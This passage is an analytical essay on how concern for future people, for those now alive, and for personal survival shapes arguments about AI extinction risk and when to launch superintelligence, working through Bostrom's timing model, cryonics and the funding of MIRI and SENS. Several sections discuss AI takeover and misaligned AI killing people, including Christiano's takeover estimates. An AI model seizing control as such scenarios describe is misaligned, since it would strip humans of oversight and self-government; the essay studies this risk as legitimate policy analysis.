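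In a newsletter, a writer for 80,000 Hours estimated the value of reducing extinction risk, and later quoted the estimate in a comment on Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 3.3 million Americans in expectation. The US government will typically spend more than $5 million to save a life, so by its own standards the reduction is worth $16.5 trillion. Worldwide, the same reduction would save 78 million lives in expectation. If it cost less than $234 billion, it would save each life for under $3,000, which the writer thought was cheaper than GiveWell's best charities could manage.

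Shulman may still have cared about the far future. He and the philosopher Elliott Thornley later advised longtermists, who do care about it, to press governments for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and to leave the overwhelming importance of the future out of their case. Longtermists who follow this advice keep their motive but change their argument to suit the audience.

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), Scott Alexander cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He told readers under about fifty that a misaligned AI might therefore kill them and everyone they knew, and he thought this a much stronger pitch than asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as we do. He wrote that philosophers whose real motive was the far future should say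 so, but he preferred to talk about existential risk with everybody else. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, published in the newsletter Slow Boring, likewise argued that the work seemed important "even without big philosophy ideas".

MacAskill replied at length. He now distinguished longtermism, the view that we should do much more to protect future generations, from strong longtermism, which makes this *the* key moral priority, and he was promoting the weaker version. He cited message tests in which the public liked appeals about children and grandchildren, while AI came near the bottom of about ten risks for which people wanted the government to prepare. Many people he encountered on Twitter dismissed AI risk as a worry for "tech bros" or a doomsday cult. (Another commenter pointed out that two of the three most popular messages were mainly about risk, which rather favours Alexander.)

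MacAskill also worried about newcomers who cared only about themselves and their contemporaries. They might learn how wonderful aligned AI could be for the present generation, "a digital immortality of bliss", decide that the risk was small by comparison, and try to speed AI up. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley. He mentioned uploading and endless life to fellow effective altruists as a reason to be careful about what they told the public.

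In the comments on Alexander's essay, a psychology professor gave a different reason for discretion. He warned that a future full of posthumans and machines would repel many Christians, Muslims and conservatives, who might not think it worth saving. He wanted effective altruists to make the long-term future sound familiar. If they had followed his advice, the Extropian vision would have disappeared from public appeals even if its believers still held it.

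MacAskill held that people should promote what they fundamentally believe, or a milder version of it, because supporters who join for another reason may leave when circumstances change. He expected that people who had joined out of fear would leave if AI progress slowed. He evidently adjusted his wording for his audience, but he presented concern for future generations as his real reason.

When Nanda (2022) wrote *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, he had recently joined the AI company Anthropic and worked on AI safety full-time. He did not really consider himself a longtermist, had some sympathy for person-affecting views, and gave people now alive considerably more weight than people in the distant future. He thought none of this had any important effect on what he should do. He argued that a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction within his lifetime was enough to justify a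 career in AI safety, and his own estimate was 10% to 20%. He concluded that the movement's introductory courses should stop dwelling on strong longtermism and "astronomical waste", the argument that every delay in settling space wastes a vast number of possible lives.

Nanda said he got much of his motivation from intellectual satisfaction and social approval, and that he liked spending time with effective altruists because AI safety felt exciting and high-status among them. He did not list his own survival or the trillions of people who might live in the future among these motives.

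*My most likely reason to die young is AI x-risk* (2022), by a 23-year-old man in Britain, made the personal appeal more directly. It compared his risk of dying from AI in the next thirty years with his risk from other causes. He wanted to show that AI endangered him, his family and his community, which he thought talk of longtermism hid. One reader asked how many good years of life he stood to lose, and observed that if you live to see human-level AI and survive a few years more, you can probably "live however long you want". This brought the old hope of living through the singularity into a health calculation, where it greatly increased the number of years lost to an early death.

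Yudkowsky already based his argument on the danger to people alive today. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes his Time magazine article, in which he predicted that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it, and that governments must therefore stop its development.

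When Yudkowsky promised in 2002 to save people from death, he had also counted only those already alive. He now warned that a superintelligence built soon would kill everyone, though he still recommended cryonics.

### How short forecasts change the case

If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, that is 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, about as many as now die from all causes worldwide in thirteen years. Even Nanda's 1% comes to 80 million. People can think this worth preventing without holding any theory about unborn people.

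However, the expected death toll among people alive today depends on when the catastrophe comes. A commenter on Lifland's essay pointed out that over a century these people will gradually die and be replaced by others. If the catastrophe came in five years, about 300 million of them would already have died of something else, and the expected toll among the rest would still be about 770 million. If it came in forty years, roughly half would already be dead, and the expected toll would fall to about 400 million, all of them at least forty years old and with fewer years left to lose. After 120 years, the toll would be practically zero.

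On an impersonal view, the date of a catastrophe matters much less, because one in 120 years would kill just as many people and cut off nearly as long a future. This helps explain when each argument was popular. In 2016 Karnofsky thought transformative AI might well be a century away, and anyone who expected to wait that long had to count future people to make the stakes large. As forecasts shortened, the same writers could leave future people out and still cite hundreds of millions of deaths.

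Paul Christiano did not rely on such a premise in his lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that September. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). He put this risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*), and at about 10% for the coming year alone (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

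Christiano told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely thing to kill most people in the room. Gibbs (2026) put this remark at the top of her Newsweek report, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. The Extropians had also talked about AI and their own survival, but they expected AI to save them. Selfish listeners who believe Christiano therefore have a reason to slow AI development, rather than speed it up as Yudkowsky's views in 1996 would have given them reason to do.

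Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that an ordinary person, or even the US president, could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. If one killed a fifth of humanity on average (an invented figure), a 50% chance of takeover would mean 800 million expected deaths, compared with four billion if it killed everyone. Christiano thought a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived, because humans would no longer govern themselves. That loss would affect living people and all their descendants, so his argument applies whether listeners care mainly about people alive today or about future generations.

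### When the risk is small or delay costs lives

Ben Millwood replied to Nanda that showing a problem is huge does not show that working on it is the best use of money. A 1% risk of extinction is a reason to act only if somebody has a good plan for lowering it, and many people in the field think some safety work is useless or makes things worse. The pitch would also fail to persuade someone already working on another huge and neglected problem, such as factory farming.

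Lifland tried to compare AI work with other causes, counting only people now alive. He assumed a 10% risk from AI, which $100 million a year for thirty years would reduce by a hundredth, to 9.9%. On those assumptions, $3 billion would save an expected eight million lives, at $375 each. GiveWell's estimate for its health charities was $4,500 per life, which made AI work look twelve times as cost-effective. But his very rough figure for animal welfare, converted into human lives, was $450, and he warned that any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. He also found it suspicious that people would reach the same conclusion whether they gave future generations equal weight or none.

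The 80,000 Hours writer who had publicised Shulman's case added that the first billion dollars would buy much more safety than later billions. He guessed that if donors spent tens of billions, an extra dollar might do only a tenth to a hundredth as much good as it did at the start. That would raise Lifland's figure to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, and over most of that range malaria nets would save lives for less money. Giving even modest weight to future people would put AI work ahead again.

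In his essay, Alexander had noted that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth about 7,000 living people, and that GiveWell's charities could save that many for $30 million. He doubted that donors would face this choice in practice, since $30 million ought to buy a much larger reduction in risk. Lifland was less sure. If $30 million bought only the one-in-a-million reduction, a donor who counted only the living should give to the health charities, while one who also counted MacAskill's 80 trillion future people would value the reduction at 80 million lives and give to AI safety. Alexander later granted that his own view rested partly on a feeling that human extinction would be worse than billions of deaths alone. Lifland thought it somewhat dishonest to leave this feeling out of a pitch, especially when asking people to give up their careers.

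These objections weaken Shulman's case for government spending less than they weaken the case for private donations. A government that pays $5 million to save one life can justify many projects that GiveWell would turn down.

Leaving out future people matters most when the proposed way to reduce risk is to delay AI. On Yudkowsky's figures from 2002, someone who counts only the living should accept a delay of no more than about 400 days for each percentage point of risk removed, while someone who also counts 80 trillion future people would accept thousands of years. MacAskill has put the chance of an AI takeover at around 3%, and removing all of that risk would justify a delay of about 1,200 days at most if only the living count. A newcomer who had joined for his own family's sake, accepted MacAskill's figure and thought that removing the risk would take several years' delay could therefore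 conclude that he ought to help build AI faster.

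## How fast to build superintelligence: what each motive implies

When Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued in 1998 about delaying the singularity by a year, neither had a way to calculate how long a delay would be worthwhile. Bostrom has since written two papers relevant to the question. In the first, he mainly counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In the second, 23 years later, he counted only people who already exist and found that launching superintelligence within a few years can be better for them, even if it might well kill everyone.

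### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives with every second of delay. If future people were computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

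From this, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than advancing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

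Even on this impersonal view, people should not wait forever, because some other disaster might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs that danger against the danger from AI. Let *x* be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except AI, and *P* the chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity if somebody launched it now. Waiting is better while *P* is falling by more than *x*(1 − *P*) a year. If *x* is 0.1% (an invented figure) and *P* is 20%, a fall of more than 0.08 percentage points a year justifies waiting.

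Bostrom then considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will come to exist anyway. If nobody now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would shorten six billion lives by about 40 years each. He thought this would be a terrible disaster, but comparable with poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several.

However, Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance that some living people will benefit below about 1%. Those who did might live for billions of subjective years, and even a small chance of that could outweigh everything else at stake for them. For this utilitarian, "it is crucial that extant people be saved", so humanity's survival alone isn't enough. She has to weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. In 2003 Bostrom did not work out where the balance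 lies.

### A gamble at 97%

He did so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. There Bostrom compares the 40 years that people now alive have left on average with the 1,400 they could expect if superintelligence went well. Launching it today has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Compared with never launching it, a launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would only raise the average to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved hard to stop, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

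At a risk of 96%, the average is 56 years, but each person would have a 4% chance of a very long life and a 96% chance of immediate death. Bostrom doesn't claim that people should accept these odds. He uses the calculation to argue that launching superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like a dangerous heart operation, since a patient who refuses the operation will die too. The comparison is his answer to people who want to halt AI, including Yudkowsky and Soares.

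The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. But most people who want a delay hope to use the time to make AI safer, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. He therefore also calculates how long to wait.

### When another year of waiting pays

In Bostrom's basic timing model, each person has a constant yearly risk of death, *m*₀, until the launch. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, so that the average remaining life is 40 years. After a successful launch the risk drops to *m*₁, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady proportional rate *r* as safety research advances, so that at time *t* it is *P* = *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). Expected remaining life is then

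*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*)/*m*₁

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Differentiating this gives a simple rule. Waiting a little longer pays as long as *P* is falling by more than

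*m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

a year. Suppose that *P* is 20%. Over the next year 2.5% of people will die, and four-fifths of them would have had a very long life if the launch had come first. That is a loss of 2.0 percentage points. The survivors get an extra year of ordinary life, worth 1/1,400 of a long one, or 0.07 points. So waiting pays if the year's safety research will lower the risk by more than about 1.9 points, from 20% to 18.1% or less.

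Since the risk falls by *rP* a year, the best time to launch comes when *rP* has dropped to that threshold. Solving for *t* gives Bostrom's formula:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
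|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

(The percentages in the top row are proportions of the remaining risk. A 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%.)

Most of the optimal waits are under ten years. When safety research is fast, a few years remove most of the danger, and after that each further year of waiting loses more lives than it saves. When it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that people may as well build superintelligence while they are alive to benefit. The waits are longest when safety research moves at an intermediate pace and the starting risk is high.

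The launch date that maximizes expected life may still be very dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is 8.8 years, which raises expected life from 700 years to 774. By then a fifth of the people in the model have died, and the launch still has a 32% chance of killing the rest. Someone with an impersonal view would find this launch date appalling.

These waits are probably too short, even for someone who counts only existing people. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of people die each year. Using that rate in the rule, with a launch risk of 20%, waiting is better than launching if the risk falls by more than about 0.55 percentage points a year, compared with 1.9 at the 2.5% rate. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each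 year, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years. The true death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the constant 2.5% rate distorts long waits less than short ones.

### What the further refinements do

The basic model values a year of life centuries from now as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future simply because it is distant, and Bostrom allows for this by discounting later years, by 3% a year in his middle case. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 are worth about 18. The 97% limit then drops to about 44%. The best wait also gets longer, because discounting reduces the value of the extra years without reducing the risk of dying at the launch. If that risk falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years when the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to 11.3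 when it starts at 50%.

He also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good, the first of the same two waits would fall to zero and the second to 6.7 years. Making life a thousand times better would change the waits little more, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this caution by valuing each extra year somewhat less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. This lengthens the waits again, though not dramatically.

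A more realistic version has two stages. In the first, nobody can yet build a fully capable system, so researchers have to study weaker ones. In the second, the system exists, and researchers can test it directly and use it in safety work. Bostrom expects safety work to progress much faster in the first weeks or months of the second stage than in the years before it. If he is right, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

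The plan depends on somebody being able to pause once the system exists. Bostrom thinks a pause then may be easier to choose than the speed of earlier research, which competition largely determines. But competition could also make companies unwilling to pause. He prefers a pause by a company that is ahead and can use its lead to work on safety, though he admits that current leads are only a few months.

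**Priority for the worse off.** Many moral philosophers think a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone badly off. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick may die before a later launch. Giving their interests extra weight therefore favours an earlier launch.

Bostrom grants that the wait for superintelligence should be much longer if one believes that a person who has lived for seventy years has had a full life and that the young should come first. But he suspects that this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

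Bostrom says his models do not support any particular policy. He leaves the impersonal view for later work, and warns that an attempt to stop AI could move the research to secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban.

### Young and old, with and without cryonics

A purely self-interested person can use the same rule with their own risk of death in place of *m*₀. Only their current risk matters in deciding whether to wait a little longer. At a yearly risk of 0.07%, a healthy 22-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting and gains a year of ordinary life. If a launch today had a 20% chance of killing her, she should wait until her own yearly risk passed about 0.09%, even if nobody was making AI any safer. An 85-year-old man with a yearly risk of 10% should wait only if the launch risk is falling by at least 7.9 percentage points a year, from 20% to about 12% in the first year.

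Yudkowsky, one of the early enthusiasts, was a teenager in 1996. A selfish teenager who feared only old age would have had little reason to hurry. But Yudkowsky also expected a war fought with nanotechnology, which could kill the young as easily as the old, and he believed at the time that a superintelligence would be good. Given those beliefs, even a selfish young man should have wanted it soon. His haste is therefore weak evidence of either selfishness or altruism, though his wish to save his grandparents does fit the rule.

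Cryonics could in principle reduce the harm of waiting, because someone who dies before the launch of superintelligence might still benefit from it. In a LessWrong discussion, one reader claimed instead that a cryonics contract gives people a personal reason to hurry superintelligence. Others replied that a person who can be revived later has less to fear from a delay, and the first reader conceded that his argument made no sense.

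Bostrom's paper leaves cryonics out, but one can extend his model to include it. The following is an illustration, not one of his results. Suppose that everyone who dies before the launch has been preserved, and that after a successful launch each of them has a chance *c* of being revived for the same long life. A death before the launch now costs only a fraction 1 − *c* of what it did. At the outset, waiting pays if *P* is falling by more than

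*m*₀(1 − *c*)(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

a year. The next table gives the fall needed when *P* is 20%, in percentage points a year.

| Yearly risk of death | No cryonics | 10% chance of revival | 50% chance of revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (early twenties) | none | none | none |
| 1% (about sixty) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's average) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10% (about 85) | 7.9 | 7.1 | 3.9 |

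The readers who corrected the first reader were right that cryonics reduces the reason to hurry, but at realistic odds the effect is small. The median LessWrong respondent gives cryonics a 10% chance of working, which reduces a person's haste by only about a tenth at any age. Young people had little reason to hurry anyway, so their haste hardly changes in absolute terms. Cryonics would need about a 50% chance of working to halve someone's haste.

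The rule also describes what people should do if they follow their interests, and those who sign up for cryonics may differ from other people to begin with. They may hate death more and be more willing to gamble on a cure, like the person Randall quoted who saw AI as a small chance of living forever, but their best one. That comparison could justify launching a risky superintelligence rather than never having one, but not launching it this year if waiting until next year would make it safer. A young person who wants to live forever should care about that added safety.

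The reader who had conceded the point about haste also worried about recruitment. It is hard to interest people in cryonics without appealing to their own survival, and explaining how revival might work usually means explaining the singularity. He feared that this would draw selfish people into AI work, where governments or business tycoons could control them with threats. He wanted writing about the singularity to attract altruists and bore everyone else. He was suspicious of the survival motive because he had hoped, as a teenager in the 1970s, to live for millions of years, and he did not think his teenage self should have been encouraged to work towards the singularity.

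The supporters who offer preservation as an alternative to rushing AI include the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who expects it to ease the pressure on a whole society. In an essay that the Cryonics Society summarises, he cites surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median 40% chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and doctors gave a median 25% chance of eventual revival. (The second figure looks like McKenzie's, which was for the survival of the information rather than for revival.)

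With a 25% chance of revival and everyone preserved, the fall needed in Bostrom's average case would be 1.4 points instead of 1.9. If only a fraction *s* of people were preserved, *c* would shrink to *sc*. Only a few thousand of the world's eight billion people have signed up, so cryonics has practically no effect on what is best for everyone alive. Bostrom made a similar point when LessWrong readers asked why he had left cryonics out. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, and might have for decades, but almost nobody uses them. He expected better medicine for ageing to be easier to spread.

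### Objections and replies

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Häggström had counted Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI. He noted that in some cases the best choice in the models is to launch immediately at a 95% risk of extinction. This happens only when waiting would make AI little or no safer.

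**Future people.** Häggström cares about later generations, which the paper leaves out. On LessWrong, where Bostrom had also posted the paper, one critic compared its moral view to that of someone who would kill anyone in order not to die. The critic pointed out that earlier generations who followed this view would have gambled the species on faint hopes of immortality. By the paper's arithmetic, a medieval king who believed a wizard had a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life, and would otherwise destroy the world, should have told him to go ahead.

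Others replied that the view is not selfish, because it counts every living person equally, and that some dedicated altruists sincerely hold it. But in this case it permits a gamble that would also suit a selfish person.

Even a small concern for posterity changes the result a good deal. One reader modified the model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, that sacrifice would extend the wait from about 9 years to about 22 and cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

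Bostrom answered that he did not think the person-affecting view was correct, nor did he endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be part of a more complex view, and so worth studying separately. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live millennia from now, so his earlier papers on the far future were even further from how governments make decisions. The critic replied that giving future people less weight is very different from not minding extinction. That seems right, and the 10% example shows how much the difference can matter.

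**Children.** Several readers objected that counting only people's own years of life ignores their wish for their children to have happy lives. Bostrom had already guessed that such concerns roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. That would be true only if people cared about equally in both directions. In another debate on the forum, a participant guessed that people mind the deaths of children and young adults perhaps five to ten times as much as they value letting the old live to 130. If so, concern for family favours waiting.

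Häggström was also angry that the paper doesn't address consent. He thought the average person would reject the question with an obscenity if asked what risk of apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He saw gambling on their behalf as a kind of paternalism. He asked for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which even he found excessive.

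When a LessWrong reader made a related complaint, Bostrom replied that a patient normally decides whether to have surgery, but that it still helps to analyse the risks first. He added that the decision would probably come from a process that was neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question was how people might nudge it. His reply defends writing the paper but doesn't answer Häggström's demand. If a few companies or governments decide, most of the people whose lives are at stake will have no say.

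In a footnote, Bostrom allows *P* to stand for the fraction of humanity that dies in the launch. One reader inferred that the simplest model would then approve of certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model only shows when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. He added that picking people to kill may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the outcome would be extremely unequal. Those are good reasons to reject the trade, but the model doesn't include them, so its figures aren't enough to decide whether a launch is right.

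The best time to launch hardly depends on how long a life the medical gains are assumed to allow. Several readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and one supposed that a million years would make an immediate launch best in nearly every case. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, launching becomes best when the risk reaches 18.6% with 1,400 years and 19.2% with a million. A slower cure also matters less than one might expect. If it took ten years after the launch to reach people, many would die before it came, but that would be true of a later launch as well.

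It matters much more whether medicine could extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI, because most of them would still be alive. But one reader complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although he models the progress of safety research in great detail. The omission is serious, because halving the yearly risk of death in his basic model would reduce the fall in AI risk needed to justify waiting from 1.9 points to 0.9.

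Some readers also feared outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using AI to keep everyone else in servitude forever. In the models, a failed launch means death and nothing worse. If a launch had a 5% chance of giving people centuries of misery as bad as the hoped-for life would be good, this would offset 5 percentage points of the chance of success.

Häggström suspected that Bostrom would disown the conclusions whenever anyone attacked them, while readers kept treating them as advice. He had nightmares about policymakers reading the paper, and worried that it would encourage Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. When someone on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper carelessly, Bostrom called that plausible and said the same had happened to much of his other writing.

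### Acceleration for the sake of the living

In *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett draws the practical conclusion that Bostrom avoids. He thinks the usual argument for delay relies on a preference for the human species, which its supporters seldom admit. He accepts that an asteroid that ended all complex life would waste the future in the way Bostrom described in 2003. But he argues that machines that replaced us might build a flourishing civilisation of their own, and that a utilitarian who counts all conscious beings equally shouldn't assume their future would be worth less than ours.

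If the far future might be just as good either way, the main question is what happens to people alive today. Barnett agrees that their deaths would be a disaster. But delaying AI would also delay cures for ageing and disease, and he cites the economist Chad Jones on how much the present generation could lose. He thinks people who put the risk of extinction below about 15% should favour acceleration for their own sake, while those who put it above 50% have good reason to delay.

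Commenters answered that we know far too little about AI civilisations to treat them as equal to ours, and that people may reasonably prefer a future that contains what humans care about. Barnett replied that our ignorance is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse. But his argument works only if the two possibilities balance almost perfectly. If we expected a future run by AI to be worth even 0.1% less than a human one, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about 10,000 years on Bostrom's 2003 figures. If we expected it to be better, a utilitarian would have a reason to welcome our replacement, which is much more than Barnett wants to claim.

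His 15% limit also leaves out how much a delay would reduce the risk. Suppose a launch today has a 15% chance of killing everyone, and a five-year pause would halve that risk. Launching today gives people an average of 1,190 years of life. With Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5%, launching after the pause gives about 1,150, so Barnett would be right to hurry. With the actual rate of about 0.8%, it gives about 1,250, so the pause is better for the people he wants to save.

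A defender of acceleration and a critic reached this point in another online debate. The critic thought a well-timed pause of about five years could halve the risk. The defender doubted that any delay would reduce it by more than a tiny amount, though he acknowledged that he had said little to justify this. They also disagreed about values. The critic would accept a year's delay if it reduced existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. He set the threshold that high mainly because he feared that outside events might make a longer wait dangerous, and without those dangers he would lower it to 0.002 points. He thought ordinary moral opinion also implied a threshold near 0.1, while the defender put it closer to 1, about the level at which deaths during the year equal the lives saved.

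The defender argued that most people care mainly about those now alive, because societies spend heavily on health care and very little on preventing extinction, and because birth rates are falling. The critic pointed out that societies also spend little on research into ageing. The defender replied that much ordinary medicine, and even campaigns against smoking, slows the damage that ageing does, and the critic partly accepted this. Spending is a poor guide to what people care about in any case, because they may neglect a danger they don't believe in.

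Bostrom's paper led to a similar argument about whether delay *harms* anyone. One supporter thought people on LessWrong avoided admitting that billions of people, including their own parents, could die because of a pause. Another reader replied that failing to help people is different from harming them, and that when someone dies of a disease, the disease is to blame. The supporter compared a government that stops AI companies with a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The comparison is fair if the operation endangers only the patient, but most people would want somebody to stop an operation that might kill the whole town.

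Cryonics came up there too, as a way to save people without hurrying. The defender of acceleration favoured it but didn't think it was enough. His reasons for haste were altruistic. He wanted to save nearly everyone on Earth and could not persuade them all to sign up, and preservation would not spare people the misery of growing old.

Alex P reports in *Alex P's Shortform* that many people who work on or follow longevity research are also excited about AI curing ageing and dismiss concerns about its safety. He expects real progress against ageing to make them less opposed to slowing AI down, because they would no longer need a superintelligence to arrive before they died.

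## Which projects gained and lost money and staff

Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal and was Facebook's first outside investor, hated the thought of dying, and in the 2000s he paid for research on both ageing and AI. In 2006 he promised the Methuselah Foundation $500,000 over three years for SENS ("Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence"), Aubrey de Grey's plan to repair the damage that ageing does to the body. According to Fight Aging!'s *Peter Thiel Gives Us All a $6 Million Challenge*, he also promised to add 50 cents to every dollar that other people gave for SENS by the end of 2009, up to $3 million, so the foundation had to raise $6 million elsewhere to collect the full amount.

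Thiel was also one of the Singularity Institute's main supporters. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's examination of the Institute's tax filings, reports that he gave $125,000 in 2007. Two other donors gave a further $198,000 that year, and a few large donors supplied most of the Institute's income. Between 2002 and 2004, the Institute's research grants went only to Yudkowsky. After the larger gifts began in 2006, it added a summer intern programme and then visiting fellowships.

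### One audience for AI and ageing

The Institute founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Admission was free until 2008, and by 2010 the conference made a surplus. De Grey spoke at the 2009 Summit, and the Institute had presented its work on AI and existential risk at a life extension conference in 2005. The reader who examined the tax filings was already a member of Alcor and gave it money, and decided after reading them to support the Institute as well.

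In December 2010 the Thiel Foundation invited wealthy guests to an evening of five-minute talks by nonprofits, including the Singularity Institute and the SENS Foundation. Fight Aging!'s *$500,000 for the SENS Foundation from the Breakthrough Philanthropy Meeting* reported that one guest, the entrepreneur Jason Hope, gave SENS $500,000.

Many people attended that year's Summit in the hope of living for centuries. Karnofsky, who had just advised GiveWell's readers against donating to the Institute, planned to attend. Two of the speakers, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were starting DeepMind, now one of the companies building advanced AI. Cade Metz's history of the field, *Genius Makers* (2021), describes how they used the Summit to meet Thiel, who became their first big investor.

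Thiel's motives are only partly on record. In 2023 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had signed up for cryonics, though he called it more of an ideological statement and did not expect it to work. A speaker biography from SMU, a university in Dallas, lists his gifts for SENS under better health and his gifts to the Singularity Institute under AI research, without presenting AI as a way to live longer. In 2018 de Grey complained to a cryptocurrency conference that Thiel "could have put more in". The gifts and pledges described here come to about $6 million at most, including $1 million that SENS Research Foundation's *2016 annual report* credits to Thiel's foundation. That total excludes his investments in biotechnology companies, but it is a small part of a fortune of billions. He may have doubted that the science would work, or hoped that other people would pay for it.

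The shared events ended in late 2012, when the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a company that ran courses for executives. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation among past donors, with a total of $1,627,000. None of the foundation's six largest recipients in 2024 worked on AI risk or ageing, according to Grantable, which sells software to grant applicants. But the largest gift, $427,000, went to DonorsTrust, which passes money on to other groups, so the money's final use is unknown.

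### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy replaced Thiel as MIRI's largest named donor. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It has given MIRI $15,925,143, almost ten times Thiel's total. In 2017 it also gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory.

It looked into research on ageing at about the same time. For Open Philanthropy's *Mechanisms of Aging*, two biochemists spent some six weeks reading and talking to researchers. They were interested in four possible advances:

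- correcting the changes in gene activity that build up with age
- removing senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but do not die
- reviving exhausted stem cells
- growing replacement tissues and organs

In one experiment, mice lived about 25% longer after researchers removed some of their senescent cells. Open Philanthropy thought people could plausibly gain several years of healthy life within ten to twenty years.

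It thought the best case for the field was helping more people reach ages that some already reach, and it was much less hopeful about defeating ageing altogether. Nick Beckstead, who drafted the assessment, estimated at least a 93% chance that by 2067 no medical treatment would be known to add 25 years to the average life of healthy adults. The forecast does not apply if transformative AI or something similar speeds up science to a historically exceptional degree. Some of his colleagues thought uploading was a more likely route to an indefinite lifespan than biology. Staff also disagreed about whether indefinite life extension would be good, because people in power might never leave and culture might stop changing.

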